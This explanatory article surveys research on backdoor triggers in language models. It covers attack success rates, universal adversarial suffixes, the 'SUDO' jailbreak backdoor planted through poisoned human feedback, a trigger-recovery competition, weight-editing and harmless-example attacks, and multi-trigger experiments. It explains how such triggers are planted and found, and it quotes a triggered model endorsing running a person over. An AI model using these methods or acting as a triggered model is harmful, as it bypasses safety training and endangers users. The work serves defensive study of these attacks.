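# Specific and universal triggers in language model backdoors

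## What makes a backdoor specific or universal

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic or some other property of the text. The idea came from image recognition. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstration on deep neural networks to 2017, when an attacker put digital stickers on training pictures of stop signs so that the trained network misread signs with stickers.

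A backdoor may make a model produce one fixed behaviour in response to one exact phrase, or it may make the model comply with any request once the phrase is present. Phrases that nobody planted may also work as triggers. These differences matter to anyone who has to find or remove a backdoor, but they are hard to define, partly because the literature uses "universal" to mean several different things.

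A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and writes by choosing likely continuations. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pre-training), then on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as instructions paired with good answers (fine-tuning). Anyone who controls some of the training examples can plant a behaviour by adding or altering examples, which is called data poisoning. Fendley and colleagues distinguish this from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

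Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant to decline everything except questions about food. Somebody slips a few hundred extra examples into the fine-tuning data. In each one, a request for a poem ends with the words "blue teapot", and the assistant writes the poem. After training, the assistant still declines to write poems unless the request contains "blue teapot". The phrase is the trigger, and writing poems is the planted behaviour. If "blue teapot" also got the assistant to give a football result, though no training example paired the two, that would be behaviour generalisation. If "green teapot" also produced a poem, that would be trigger generalisation.

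### Attack success rate and baseline rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. For a trigger *t* and a behaviour *b*, with *N* test requests,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t,b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_b\big(M(x_i\oplus t)\big)$$

Here *M* is the backdoored model, *x*ᵢ ⊕ *t* is the *i*-th request with the trigger added, and *s*_b is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues use this form in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), counting a success when the output equals the attacker's target. Their attack on a toxic-comment detector reached an ASR of at least 97% with 3% of the training data poisoned. Longer outputs rarely match a target word for word, so Fendley and colleagues allow any score between 0 and 1, for instance to rate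 how insulting a paragraph is.

An ASR means little without a baseline rate, which is how often the same behaviour appears without a trained trigger:

$$\mathrm{base}(b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_b\big(M_0(x_i)\big)$$

*M*₀ is the model before poisoning, and the requests contain no trigger. If the clean cooking assistant already wrote poems on 60% of requests, an ASR of 65% would mean the backdoor had little effect.

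Another way to measure the baseline is to run the poisoned model without the trigger. The two baselines agree unless the poisoning has also changed how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. Li and colleagues test for such changes separately by running the poisoned model on ordinary inputs, a check they call functionality.

### Triggers in rows, behaviours in columns

A table can show which phrases trigger which behaviours. Each row is a phrase added to the request, each column is a behaviour, and each cell gives ASR minus baseline, in percentage points. For example, if the backdoored assistant writes 97 poems in response to 100 poem requests containing "blue teapot", and the clean assistant writes 2 in response to the same requests without the phrase, the cell reads 95. Each column needs its own test requests, because a request for a poem doesn't test whether the assistant will give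 football results.

The table below covers four imaginary versions of the cooking assistant. All its numbers are invented.

| Model | Phrase added | Poem | Football result | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue teapot | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| A | seven lanterns | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | blue teapot | 95 | 91 | 88 |
| B | seven lanterns | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | blue teapot | 95 | 1 | 0 |
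| C | seven lanterns | 93 | 0 | 1 |
| C | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | blue teapot | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| D | seven lanterns | 89 | 87 | 85 |
| D | none | 88 | 86 | 87 |

Model A has one filled cell, so its backdoor is narrow. It pairs one fixed behaviour with a specific trigger, which fires only on one exact phrase or something close to it. Model B has a filled row, so "blue teapot" is a universal trigger. Model C has a filled column because two phrases lead to the same behaviour. Model D has every cell filled, including those in the rows where nobody added a phrase, so it has no real backdoor. Its training has damaged its general tendency to decline requests. If the testers had subtracted D's own rate without a phrase instead of the clean model's rate, D's top row would be 2, 0 and 1, and the table would not have shown this damage.

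Interpreting the numbers requires a record of what the attacker trained. The attacker could have planted both phrases to produce the results in C's column, which would make C a multi-trigger backdoor of the kind that several experiments build on purpose. The attacker could also have planted only "blue teapot", with "seven lanterns" coming to work without any training, and only this second case would be trigger generalisation. Similarly, football results along a row count as behaviour generalisation only if the poisoned examples had nothing to do with football.

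Some disagreements about reach arise because people divide the rows and columns more or less finely. "Seven lanterns" is a weak test of whether A's trigger is specific, because it barely resembles "blue teapot". Rows for "blue teapots" and "green teapot" would test this better. Some triggers are also broad by design. Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as the inserted string "cf", from meta-triggers, where the attacker changes a property of a sentence, such as its syntax or style. A syntactic trigger fires on many sentences that never occurred in training, and this may be exactly what the attacker intended.

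Columns raise a similar problem, because the number of filled cells depends on how behaviours are named. Model B could reasonably be described as having only one new behaviour, "ignores its restrictions", and so only one filled cell. But under any naming, the trigger works beyond what it was trained on if the poisoned examples contained only poems and it now also makes the model produce football results and translations.

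Averages hide all of this. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which attacks text classifiers, reports two. One is the mean ASR over all triggers, each scored on the label it tends to produce. The other takes the best trigger for each label and averages over labels. Calculated from model C's cells, the first is 94 and the second is about 32. Model A, which has a single trigger, gets 95 and 32, so the two averages together barely distinguish a narrow backdoor from a filled column. A classifier also gives each input only one label, so a trigger in a classifier cannot fill a row. Whether one trigger can produce many behaviours becomes a serious question only for models that write free text.

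### Three uses of the word "universal"

Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning, complain that researchers use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up little of the data. Researchers also use "universal" inconsistently.

The oldest use is about inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single faint pattern that made image classifiers mislabel most natural pictures when they added it to them. "Universal" meant that the pattern did not depend on the picture. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoors in image models, gives the formal version. A small change *v* is universal for a classifier *k* if

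$$\Pr_{x}\big[k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big]\ \geq\ 1-\delta$$

so that, for a randomly drawn input *x*, the change alters the predicted class with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In terms of the table this is a property of one cell, since the ASR in a cell is already an average over many requests. By this standard most successful backdoors are universal, including the narrow one in model A: "blue teapot" works on whichever poem the user asks for.

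In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) use "universal" to describe the breadth of behaviour a trigger unlocks. Their trigger word makes the model comply with any harmful request.

Du and colleagues call a backdoor universal if it survives when users adapt the model to their own tasks. Their attacker publishes a poisoned pre-trained model without knowing what people will use it for. Users download it and fine-tune it to sort film reviews or filter spam, and the trigger words still force particular labels in the finished classifier. The attack ties each trigger word to its own region of the model's internal representations and spreads those regions apart, in the hope that any later task will assign them different labels. The same trigger may force "positive" in one user's classifier and "spam" in another's, but it forces a single label within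 each classifier. Du and colleagues score universality as an average over tasks, types of pre-trained model and ways of adapting a model. Fendley and colleagues call this property persistence, which is a better name, and measure it as the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after a given change to the model.

From here on, a universal trigger is one that releases many behaviours, whatever request it is attached to. A universal trigger can also be specific, meaning that only one exact phrase activates the backdoor. Model B has such a trigger, because "seven lanterns" does not activate its backdoor.

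### Triggers that nobody planted

The term "universal adversarial trigger" is a further source of confusion, because it involves no backdoor. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for strings found by searching unpoisoned models. The search needs access to the model's internals. To make a film review classifier label positive reviews negative, the search puts a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews. It then computes how the model's error would change if each filler word's representation moved slightly, and uses that gradient to estimate which word from the whole vocabulary would push the predictions furthest towards "negative". It swaps in the best candidates and repeats the process on new batches until the string stops changing.

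Adding the resulting string, "zoning tapping fiennes", to the front of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell further with longer strings, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten.

Part of the explanation lies in the training data. In a separate task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the true inferences as contradictions. "Nobody" was also the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label in the training data. The model had learned an unintended shortcut, and the search found it. Both strings are universal only in the older sense, because they work on almost any input of the right kind but each produces one wrong label and so fills one cell.

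The natural way to tell a planted trigger from a found one is to try the string on a clean copy of the model, where a found string still works. Rando and Tramèr ran a similar check on reward models, which score answers during training, and found that those trained only on clean data did not react to the trigger word. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a planted trigger can partly rely on a weakness the model already had. Du and colleagues, for example, use the search method of Wallace and colleagues to choose which rare words to plant. *BackWeak* examines the same issue for images, looking at how far the triggers in earlier backdoor papers act as adversarial perturbations in their own right.

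Researchers have disagreed for some years about whether a string found by searching one model also works on others. Wallace and colleagues reported transfer on every task they tried, but their figures are uneven. One string, built to make a reading-comprehension model answer "new york" to questions that begin with "where", succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model they searched and between 5.9% and 9.4% on three others. A later paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested strings meant to make chat models comply with unsafe requests on 13 open models and found that transfer between them was inconsistent. Models whose safety training used preference optimisation, which teaches from comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to break in this way.

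That title slightly overstates the case. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) took 100 harmful requests, searched for 100 strings per request on each of four models, and then tried the strings on the other requests. Their results form a grid of strings against requests, much like the table above. They leave out requests that succeed without any string, which serves as a rough baseline. Strings transferred to other requests and other models, but unevenly. The grid was dense for Qwen 2.5 and sparse for Llama 3.2, and some strings failed on the request they came from but succeeded on others. Strings found on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2.

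*Snare* (2026) reports a more extreme result, in which strings found on a base model never worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. Those versions seem to be the ones trained in the paper as a defence against such strings, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

Ball and colleagues also suggest why one string can make a model comply with many different requests. Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Strings that pushed the activations further against this direction transferred better, whereas similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in success. If a model's refusals of very different requests share one direction, a string that pushes against it can unlock many of those requests, even in a model that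 was never poisoned. The evidence is largely correlational, although the team used their measure of this push to make existing attacks succeed more often. The largest of the four models they studied has only 13 billion parameters.

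## The universal jailbreak backdoor, one trigger for every harmful request

Backdoors with a wide reach first appeared in encoders such as Google's BERT, which are language models that turn a text into a list of numbers called a representation. Users add a small classifying layer and fine-tune the two together on their own labelled texts. As in the attack by Du and colleagues, someone who publishes a poisoned encoder doesn't know which labels users will choose, so they can't tie a trigger to any of them in advance.

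Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, avoided this problem by tying the trigger to a representation instead of a label. They chose a list of numbers in advance and trained the encoder to produce it for every text containing the trigger. In their example, a sentence praising *Harry Potter* gets an ordinary representation, but one praising *Don Quixote*, the trigger, gets a list of all ones. To keep the encoder working on ordinary texts, during training they penalised any difference between it and a frozen clean copy.

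The classifying layer that a user adds later receives the same representation for every triggered text, so it gives all of them the same label. The attacker can't choose that label, because it depends on the user's data, the new layer's random starting values and the course of fine-tuning. This hardly matters to an attacker who only wants wrong answers, but one who wants spam to pass as ordinary mail needs a trigger that happens to produce the right label. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers with different representations, expecting them to produce different labels.

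In practice, different triggers often forced the same label. Du and colleagues used this method to plant three triggers in BERT, then fine-tuned the model to detect toxic tweets, a two-label task. In one version of the attack, the triggers worked on every test input but all forced the same label. Their own attack, UOR, spreads the representations apart, and it reached both labels once they also searched for suitable trigger words. Coverage was worse on tasks with more labels. On a 14-topic task, UOR's 15 triggers could force only 64% of the topics with a success rate of at least 90%, compared with 21% for the older method. According to Du and colleagues, *BadPre* (2021), another attack on encoders, trains the encoder to predict random words when the trigger is present, which spoils the later classifier's answers without steering them toward particular labels.

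These triggers make the model lose the content of the rest of the text, because it represents every triggered input with the same numbers. That works for attacking a classifier, but a chatbot with such a backdoor would lose the content of the question. An attacker who wants a chatbot to answer any harmful question needs a trigger that preserves this content and changes how the model responds to it.

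### Poisoning human feedback

Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger of this kind through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They called it a universal jailbreak backdoor. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, which came from the AI company Anthropic, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and marked the less harmful of two responses. Each comparison gives a prompt *p*, a chosen response *x*⁺ and a rejected response *x*⁻. Developers then train a reward model *r*, which assigns a number to any prompt and response, by minimising

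$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(p,x^{+})-r(p,x^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The formula has no term for harm, so the reward model learns whatever distinguishes the responses people chose from those they rejected. A dishonest annotator can therefore manipulate what the model learns.

In the second stage, the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model π to increase

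$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(p)}\big[r(p,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(p)\,\|\,\pi_0(p)\big)$$

leaving aside a further term that preserves general language ability. The first part is the average score. The second penalises the model for moving away from π₀, its state before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The attacker in this scenario is one of the annotators. This person writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word, "SUDO", named after the command that gives administrator rights on Unix computers, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the word to a share of the existing prompts and swapping the chosen and rejected responses. If *x*⁺ now stands for the safer response and *t* for the trigger, the attacker wants a reward model for which

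$$r(p,x^{+})>r(p,x^{-})\quad\text{but}\quad r(p\oplus t,x^{+})<r(p\oplus t,x^{-})$$

The second stage should then reward the language model for safe responses to ordinary prompts and for harmful responses to triggered ones.

### How much poison each stage needed

The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives results for the 7-billion version. Accuracy is the share of about 2,200 test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher.

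| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the final chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | no |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | no |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | only with changes to the attack or training |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | no |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | yes, stronger |

Poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts to 42.5%. If the trigger reversed every judgement, a model that is right 73% of the time would be right 27% of the time. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons came close to this full reversal, which explains why further poisoning made little difference. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so a developer who ran the usual tests would have noticed nothing. Six other trigger strings, including a single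 dollar sign, worked about as well on the reward model.

The chat model needed about ten times as much poison. Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 held-out prompts, each with and without "SUDO". They then removed the trigger from the prompts, so that it couldn't influence the scores, and had a clean reward model score the responses. At 5% poisoning, the trigger produced harmful responses even on topics that the model had not seen in training, while the average score for untriggered prompts stayed the same. The 13-billion-parameter model became vulnerable at the same poisoning rate. Adding "SUDO" had no effect on a model trained on clean data.

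Rando and Tramèr reported these results as average reward scores, which don't translate into an attack success rate. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) gives percentages for the released 7-billion-parameter model with 10% poisoning, tested on three collections of harmful prompts. An automatic classifier judged that the model complied with 89% to 90% of triggered prompts and 17% to 31% of untriggered ones. Fewer than 1% of the responses were longer than one sentence. The samples that Rando and Tramèr published at this poisoning rate are also short. For example, when asked how to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene, the triggered 13-billion-parameter model replied "Got it!" Such a model no longer refuses, but its replies are of little use to a criminal. The samples at 5% poisoning include some longer answers.

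### Why the universal version was harder to plant

Rando and Tramèr compare their attack with one by Wan and colleagues on ordinary supervised fine-tuning. That attack needed around 100 poisoned examples, but each backdoor had a narrow target, such as negative text about a chosen entity. Rando and Tramèr's figure of five per cent of the preference data is roughly 2,100 conversations.

The difficulty lies mostly in the second stage of RLHF. In supervised fine-tuning an attacker can write the exact answer the model should learn, but in RLHF the attacker only writes prompts and chooses between responses, and by the PPO stage can influence only the prompts. The language model has to produce a harmful response by itself before the reward model can reinforce it, and most of its training pushes it towards safe responses. More poisoning helps because it strengthens the reward model's reversed preferences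 and gives the language model more triggered prompts to train on.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. With 3% poisoning, the attack failed after one pass through the data but succeeded after two. Two passes at 3% contain more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, yet the resulting backdoor was weaker. This may be because the reward model at 3% still scored the safer response higher in 38% of triggered cases, as the table shows, and so gave the language model a less consistent signal. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

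These results depend on developers reusing the annotators' prompts in the PPO stage and on nobody checking the labels. The data also came from an existing collection, so the attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack. Better quality checks would raise the share of data that the attacker must poison, and freer choice of prompts might lower it.

A trigger limited to one topic was easier to plant. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, 3% was enough. The trigger then worked well on prompts about murder but had limited effect on other harmful topics. A broader trigger therefore seems to need more poison, but breadth may not be the only reason, because putting all the poison into one topic also makes it much denser there than 5% spread over the whole dataset would be.

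With murder-only poisoning at 3%, the reward model's accuracy fell to 30.2% on triggered test prompts of every kind, lower than with random poisoning at the same rate. The trigger therefore spread across topics in the reward model but largely failed to do so in the chat model, possibly because every triggered prompt in the chat model's PPO training was about murder.

Rando and Tramèr attribute the successful backdoor's breadth to reinforcement learning. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, at 5% and 10% poisoning, and the trigger did not generalize to unseen prompts and topics. This result holds for the models and data they used, but not for supervised fine-tuning in general, because later attackers planted broad triggers without any reinforcement learning.

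### A competition to recover the triggers

A defender who suspects such a backdoor would want to find the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different trigger, and used a poisoning rate of 25% to make the backdoors strong. For each model, contestants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when added to any question, would make the model's answer as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

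Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The average score, summed over the five models, was 12.0 with no added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The winning team reached −33.4. The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, reached −29.7 and recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

Both leading entries looked for triggers by comparing the five models. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes these numbers most for tokens that occur unusually often. Because all five models came from the same original and had different triggers, the teams could see which tokens' numbers had changed most in each. A real defender could rarely do this, since someone who has downloaded a single suspicious model has no related models to compare it with. The third-placed team, which did not compare the models,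 searched for strings that made harmful answers more likely and scored −20.4.

Two submitted strings, both for the same model, beat its planted trigger. The better one came from the winning team, TML, which had noticed that two of the models tended to refuse with nearly the same message. TML looked for tokens that made this message less likely and used them to narrow its search. On one of these models, the resulting string scored −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger, and shared no tokens with it. The other string, from the fifth-placed team, scored −6.0. Rando and colleagues, who count only the TML string, take the rarity of such cases as evidence that planted backdoors set a strong upper bound on a model's undesired behaviour. Twelve entries are weak evidence for that claim, and both strings exceeded the bound.

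The scores don't show whether the TML string activated the planted backdoor by another route or exploited an ordinary weakness, like the universal adversarial triggers that Wallace and colleagues found in unpoisoned models. Testing the string on an unpoisoned copy of the model would help settle this. On one model, five random strings also lowered the average score, from 2.8 to −0.5, though the planted trigger lowered it to −12.1. Part of a recovered string's effect may therefore come from adding any odd text to the prompt.

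### Other ways to plant the trigger

Baumann (2024), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, applied the poisoned-feedback attack to four newer training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), and questioned their robustness. DPO uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model or a PPO stage. This removes the step at which small amounts of poisoned data lost their effect in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. DPO also trains the language model on the harmful response that an attacker marks as preferred, so the model no longer has to generate one by chance. One would therefore expect DPO to need less poisoned data than RLHF.

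Chen and colleagues created a backdoor without poisoned training data. Their method, JailbreakEdit, changes the weights of a trained model, so it requires full access to them. It builds on techniques for correcting individual facts in language models, which assume that certain layers work somewhat like a lookup table, where one internal pattern retrieves another. JailbreakEdit changes one layer so that the trigger's pattern retrieves one that makes the model begin with an acceptance phrase such as "Sure" or "Here are". The edit took about 16 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. The edit contains no harmful answers, so any harmful content in the responses comes from the model's earlier training.

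Getting the model to say "Sure" was often not enough, because it could still refuse a moment later. On one collection of prompts, an older editing technique that linked the trigger only to "Sure" succeeded 37% of the time, while JailbreakEdit reached 64% with four acceptance phrases and 71% with sixteen. But on another collection, the older technique did better than the four-phrase version, 67% to 61%.

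Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, achieved something similar with supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples. Their poisoned examples pair a trigger and an innocent question with a helpful answer that begins with a fixed, agreeable opening. The model learns to produce this opening whenever the trigger appears. When a user later adds the trigger to a harmful request, the model produces the opening and tends to continue with a harmful answer. Like Chen and colleagues, they found that the model often still refused after a bare "Sure", so they had to use longer openings. They poisoned 10% of the 500 training examples.

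The table below shows the share of harmful requests that led to a successful attack. Chen and colleagues judged success with an automatic classifier, while Kong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their test prompts also differed, so their figures are not comparable. The last column shows the baseline, which is the model before editing for JailbreakEdit and the same model fine-tuned only on clean examples for the other attacks.

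| Attack | Model | With trigger | Without trigger | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit, four phrases | Llama 2 7B | 62.9% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| JailbreakEdit, four phrases | Vicuna 7B | 86.8% | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| JailbreakEdit, four phrases | ChatGLM2 6B | 76.2% | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| Harmless answers | Llama 3 8B | 79.2% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Harmless answers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.2% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
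| Harmful answers | Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 70.0% | 4.2% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.7% | 66.7% | 3.3% |

The two bottom rows come from BadNets, an older attack that Kong and colleagues ran for comparison. It pairs the trigger with harmful questions and harmful answers. Its success rate with the trigger is fairly high, but the model complied almost as often without it. Four other attacks based on harmful answers showed the same pattern. These models resemble model D, the imaginary cooking assistant that had lost all its restrictions. The training data probably explains this. The other 90% of the examples were ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, which did little to keep the model refusing harmful requests when the trigger was absent. In Rando and Tramèr's data, by contrast, at least 90% of the comparisons rewarded safe responses to untriggered prompts.

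Harmless examples also pass through safety filters. When Kong and colleagues automatically filtered out suspicious examples before training, the success rate with the trigger on Llama 3 fell to 16.7% for BadNets but rose to 86.7% for their own attack.

Their figures may overstate how much of this effect the poisoning caused. They chose their trigger by searching for a string that already pushed a clean model towards agreeable openings, so it may work partly as an ordinary adversarial string. The natural control is the trigger's success rate on a model fine-tuned only on clean examples, but they leave that figure blank in their main comparison.

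### Does the trigger simply switch off refusal?

These triggers may all work on so many requests because a chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests usually still has the knowledge needed to answer them. If refusal is a single shared behaviour, an attacker who plants a trigger that switches it off gains access to everything it was blocking. Such a trigger would be universal over requests, but it could not make the model slip errors into computer code or recommend a particular bank, because refusal does not prevent those things.

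The experiments with JailbreakEdit and with harmless answers support this explanation best. In both, the attackers showed the model no harmful answers, yet it gave harmful answers on many subjects. The support from JailbreakEdit is a little weaker because Chen and colleagues computed the trigger's internal pattern from prompts chosen to cover most of the topics that chatbots refuse to discuss, so some of the breadth came from the choice of prompts. Kong and colleagues' poisoned examples contained only innocent questions, so their trigger had to generalize to harmful ones.

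Chen and colleagues also found that the edit changed Llama 2's three most likely first words on harmful prompts from "I", "As" and "Sorry", the usual openings of a refusal, to "Here", "Sure" and "There". The TML string from the competition also fits this pattern, since the team found it by making one standard refusal less likely, and it then drew out harmful answers to a whole set of questions. So does the earlier finding of Ball and colleagues that strings which push against a single refusal direction inside a model transfer better between requests.

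Other results suggest that refusal has several parts. If a single mechanism controlled all refusals, a trigger trained on murder requests should also have worked on fraud requests, and in Rando and Tramèr's chat model it mostly didn't. The models that began with "Sure" and then refused could still refuse after an agreeable opening. Chen and colleagues' edited models also kept some caution. With the trigger present, they gave fewer flat refusals but more responses that warned of possible harm or recommended professional help.

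The explanation also fits poisoned feedback less well than it fits the later attacks. Rando and Tramèr's simulated annotator rewarded more than compliance, because the swapped labels marked the more harmful of two responses as the preferred one. A model could satisfy such a reward by giving bad advice even where there was nothing to refuse. In one published sample, the question is whether it would be best to run over a person who is standing in front of the car and won't move. A model that had merely stopped refusing could still answer no. With the trigger, the 13-billion-parameter model with 5% poisoning answered that yes, it was the only way to get the person out of the way. One sample proves little, but it suggests that this trigger made the model favour harmful answers as such, which is a broader change than the loss of refusal.

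An experiment could test which possibility is right by adding the trigger to harmless requests, such as a question about a mild headache or a request to sort a list. If the trigger only removes refusal, the answers should be about as good as the clean model's, perhaps with a more agreeable opening. If it makes the model favour harm, some of the medical advice should become dangerous. The success rates above can't be used to distinguish these outcomes, because they all come from prompts chosen to elicit harmful answers. They show that one trigger can work on a wide range of forbidden requests, but misalignment behind a trigger, where a model behaves badly without being asked to, needs separate evidence.

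## Experiments that plant several triggers in one model

An attacker who plants the trigger "SUDO" in a chatbot can use that one phrase to get many harmful answers. An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same behaviour. These triggers might interfere with each other, or together they might make the model react to inputs that nobody planted.

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, looked for both effects in three small open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on ten tasks of about 500 examples each. To plant a trigger, they inserted a two-word name into 150 examples from three sentiment tasks and two toxicity tasks, and replaced the correct labels with the attacker's. For example, a review praising a film would contain "James Bond" and be labeled "negative". Each trigger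 poisoned 3% of the data, so three triggers poisoned 9%.

The team tested the models on classification tasks that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models gave the attacker's label, with each trigger planted alone and with all three planted together. The team did not plant "Tom Jerry" in any model, so its rate is the baseline.

| Model | Planted | "James Bond" | "Martin King" | "Paris France" | "Tom Jerry" |
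|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | alone | 89.45 | 90.11 | 91.67 | 19.87 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | together | 88.21 | 90.23 | 91.47 | 20.98 |
| Gemma 2-2B | alone | 98.55 | 95.88 | 94.44 | 20.11 |
| Gemma 2-2B | together | 98.82 | 96.54 | 94.92 | 21.73 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | alone | 89.05 | 90.88 | 91.18 | 18.76 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | together | 89.12 | 92.33 | 90.72 | 18.37 |

The models mislabel about a fifth of these inputs anyway, so "James Bond" adds about 70 percentage points on LLaMA when planted alone and 67 when planted with the others. No trigger changed by more than 1.5 points. A later experiment in the same paper gives 86.76% for LLaMA trained only on "James Bond", almost 3 points below the first figure. The experiment shows no interference, but it could easily have missed a small amount.

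Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the triggers occupy "distinct and non-conflicting regions" of the model's internal representations. The success rates can't establish this, because all three triggers were meant to produce the same flipped label, and a model that treated them as one trigger would have scored just as well. Triggers that lead to different outputs would be a harder test.

### Triggers with different targets

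Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, ran this test on image classifiers. They planted ten kinds of trigger at once, including a single changed pixel, a small checkerboard and a slight warping of the whole image. They used each trigger to poison a separate 1% of the training images. When all ten triggers targeted the same label, their average success rate was 98.50%. The average fell to 88.04% when each trigger moved an image to the next class in the list, and to 86.40% when the targets were random.

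Two triggers account for most of the fall with random targets. The checkerboard dropped from 100% to 51.61%, and a slightly altered version of it dropped from 99.75% to 41.76%. The other eight stayed above 88%. The classifiers probably could not reliably tell the two checkerboards apart, which did no harm while both led to the same label. If so, similar triggers reinforce each other when they share a behaviour but interfere with each other when they don't. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested only the case where similar triggers share a behaviour.

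The order of planting also matters. When Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the triggers in sequence, later triggers often overwrote earlier ones. The single-pixel trigger fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after they planted the checkerboard, and to 2.48% after the next trigger. Some triggers later recovered. The checkerboard had dropped to 45% but returned to 100% when the team planted a trigger called Dynamic. Li and colleagues call this cross-activation and suggest that these patterns have similar pixels. It is a form of trigger generalisation as this report uses the term, because training on one pattern changed the response to another.

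Even when all the triggers in a chat model share one behaviour, their success can depend on what that behaviour is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, planted multiple triggers in four chat models, training a separate copy for each behaviour. The triggers made the models give a fixed refusal message in 90% to 96% of cases, about as often as a single-word trigger did. They steered the sentiment of the models' answers in only 12% to 28% of cases, compared with 65% to 92% for the single word. A change of tone may be harder to learn than a fixed message from a few examples per trigger, but interference between the triggers could also explain the lower figures.

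### Near and far triggers

In their second experiment, Sivapiromrat and colleagues varied how similar the planted triggers were. They measured similarity using token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for its vocabulary. Words that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. They took the 100 nearest neighbours of "James" and of "Bond", paired them into new two-word triggers such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", and ranked these by closeness to "James Bond". They then trained separate models on "James Bond" plus triggers from ranks 1 to 10 (near), 11 to 50 (middle) or 51 to 100 (far).

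The full phrase worked about equally well in every model. The models differed when the team tested single words, which it had never planted on their own. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Word added | Trained on "James Bond" only | With near triggers | With middle triggers | With far triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | James | 42.73 | 70.90 | 52.12 | 43.00 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Bond | 40.76 | 51.81 | 46.43 | 44.81 |
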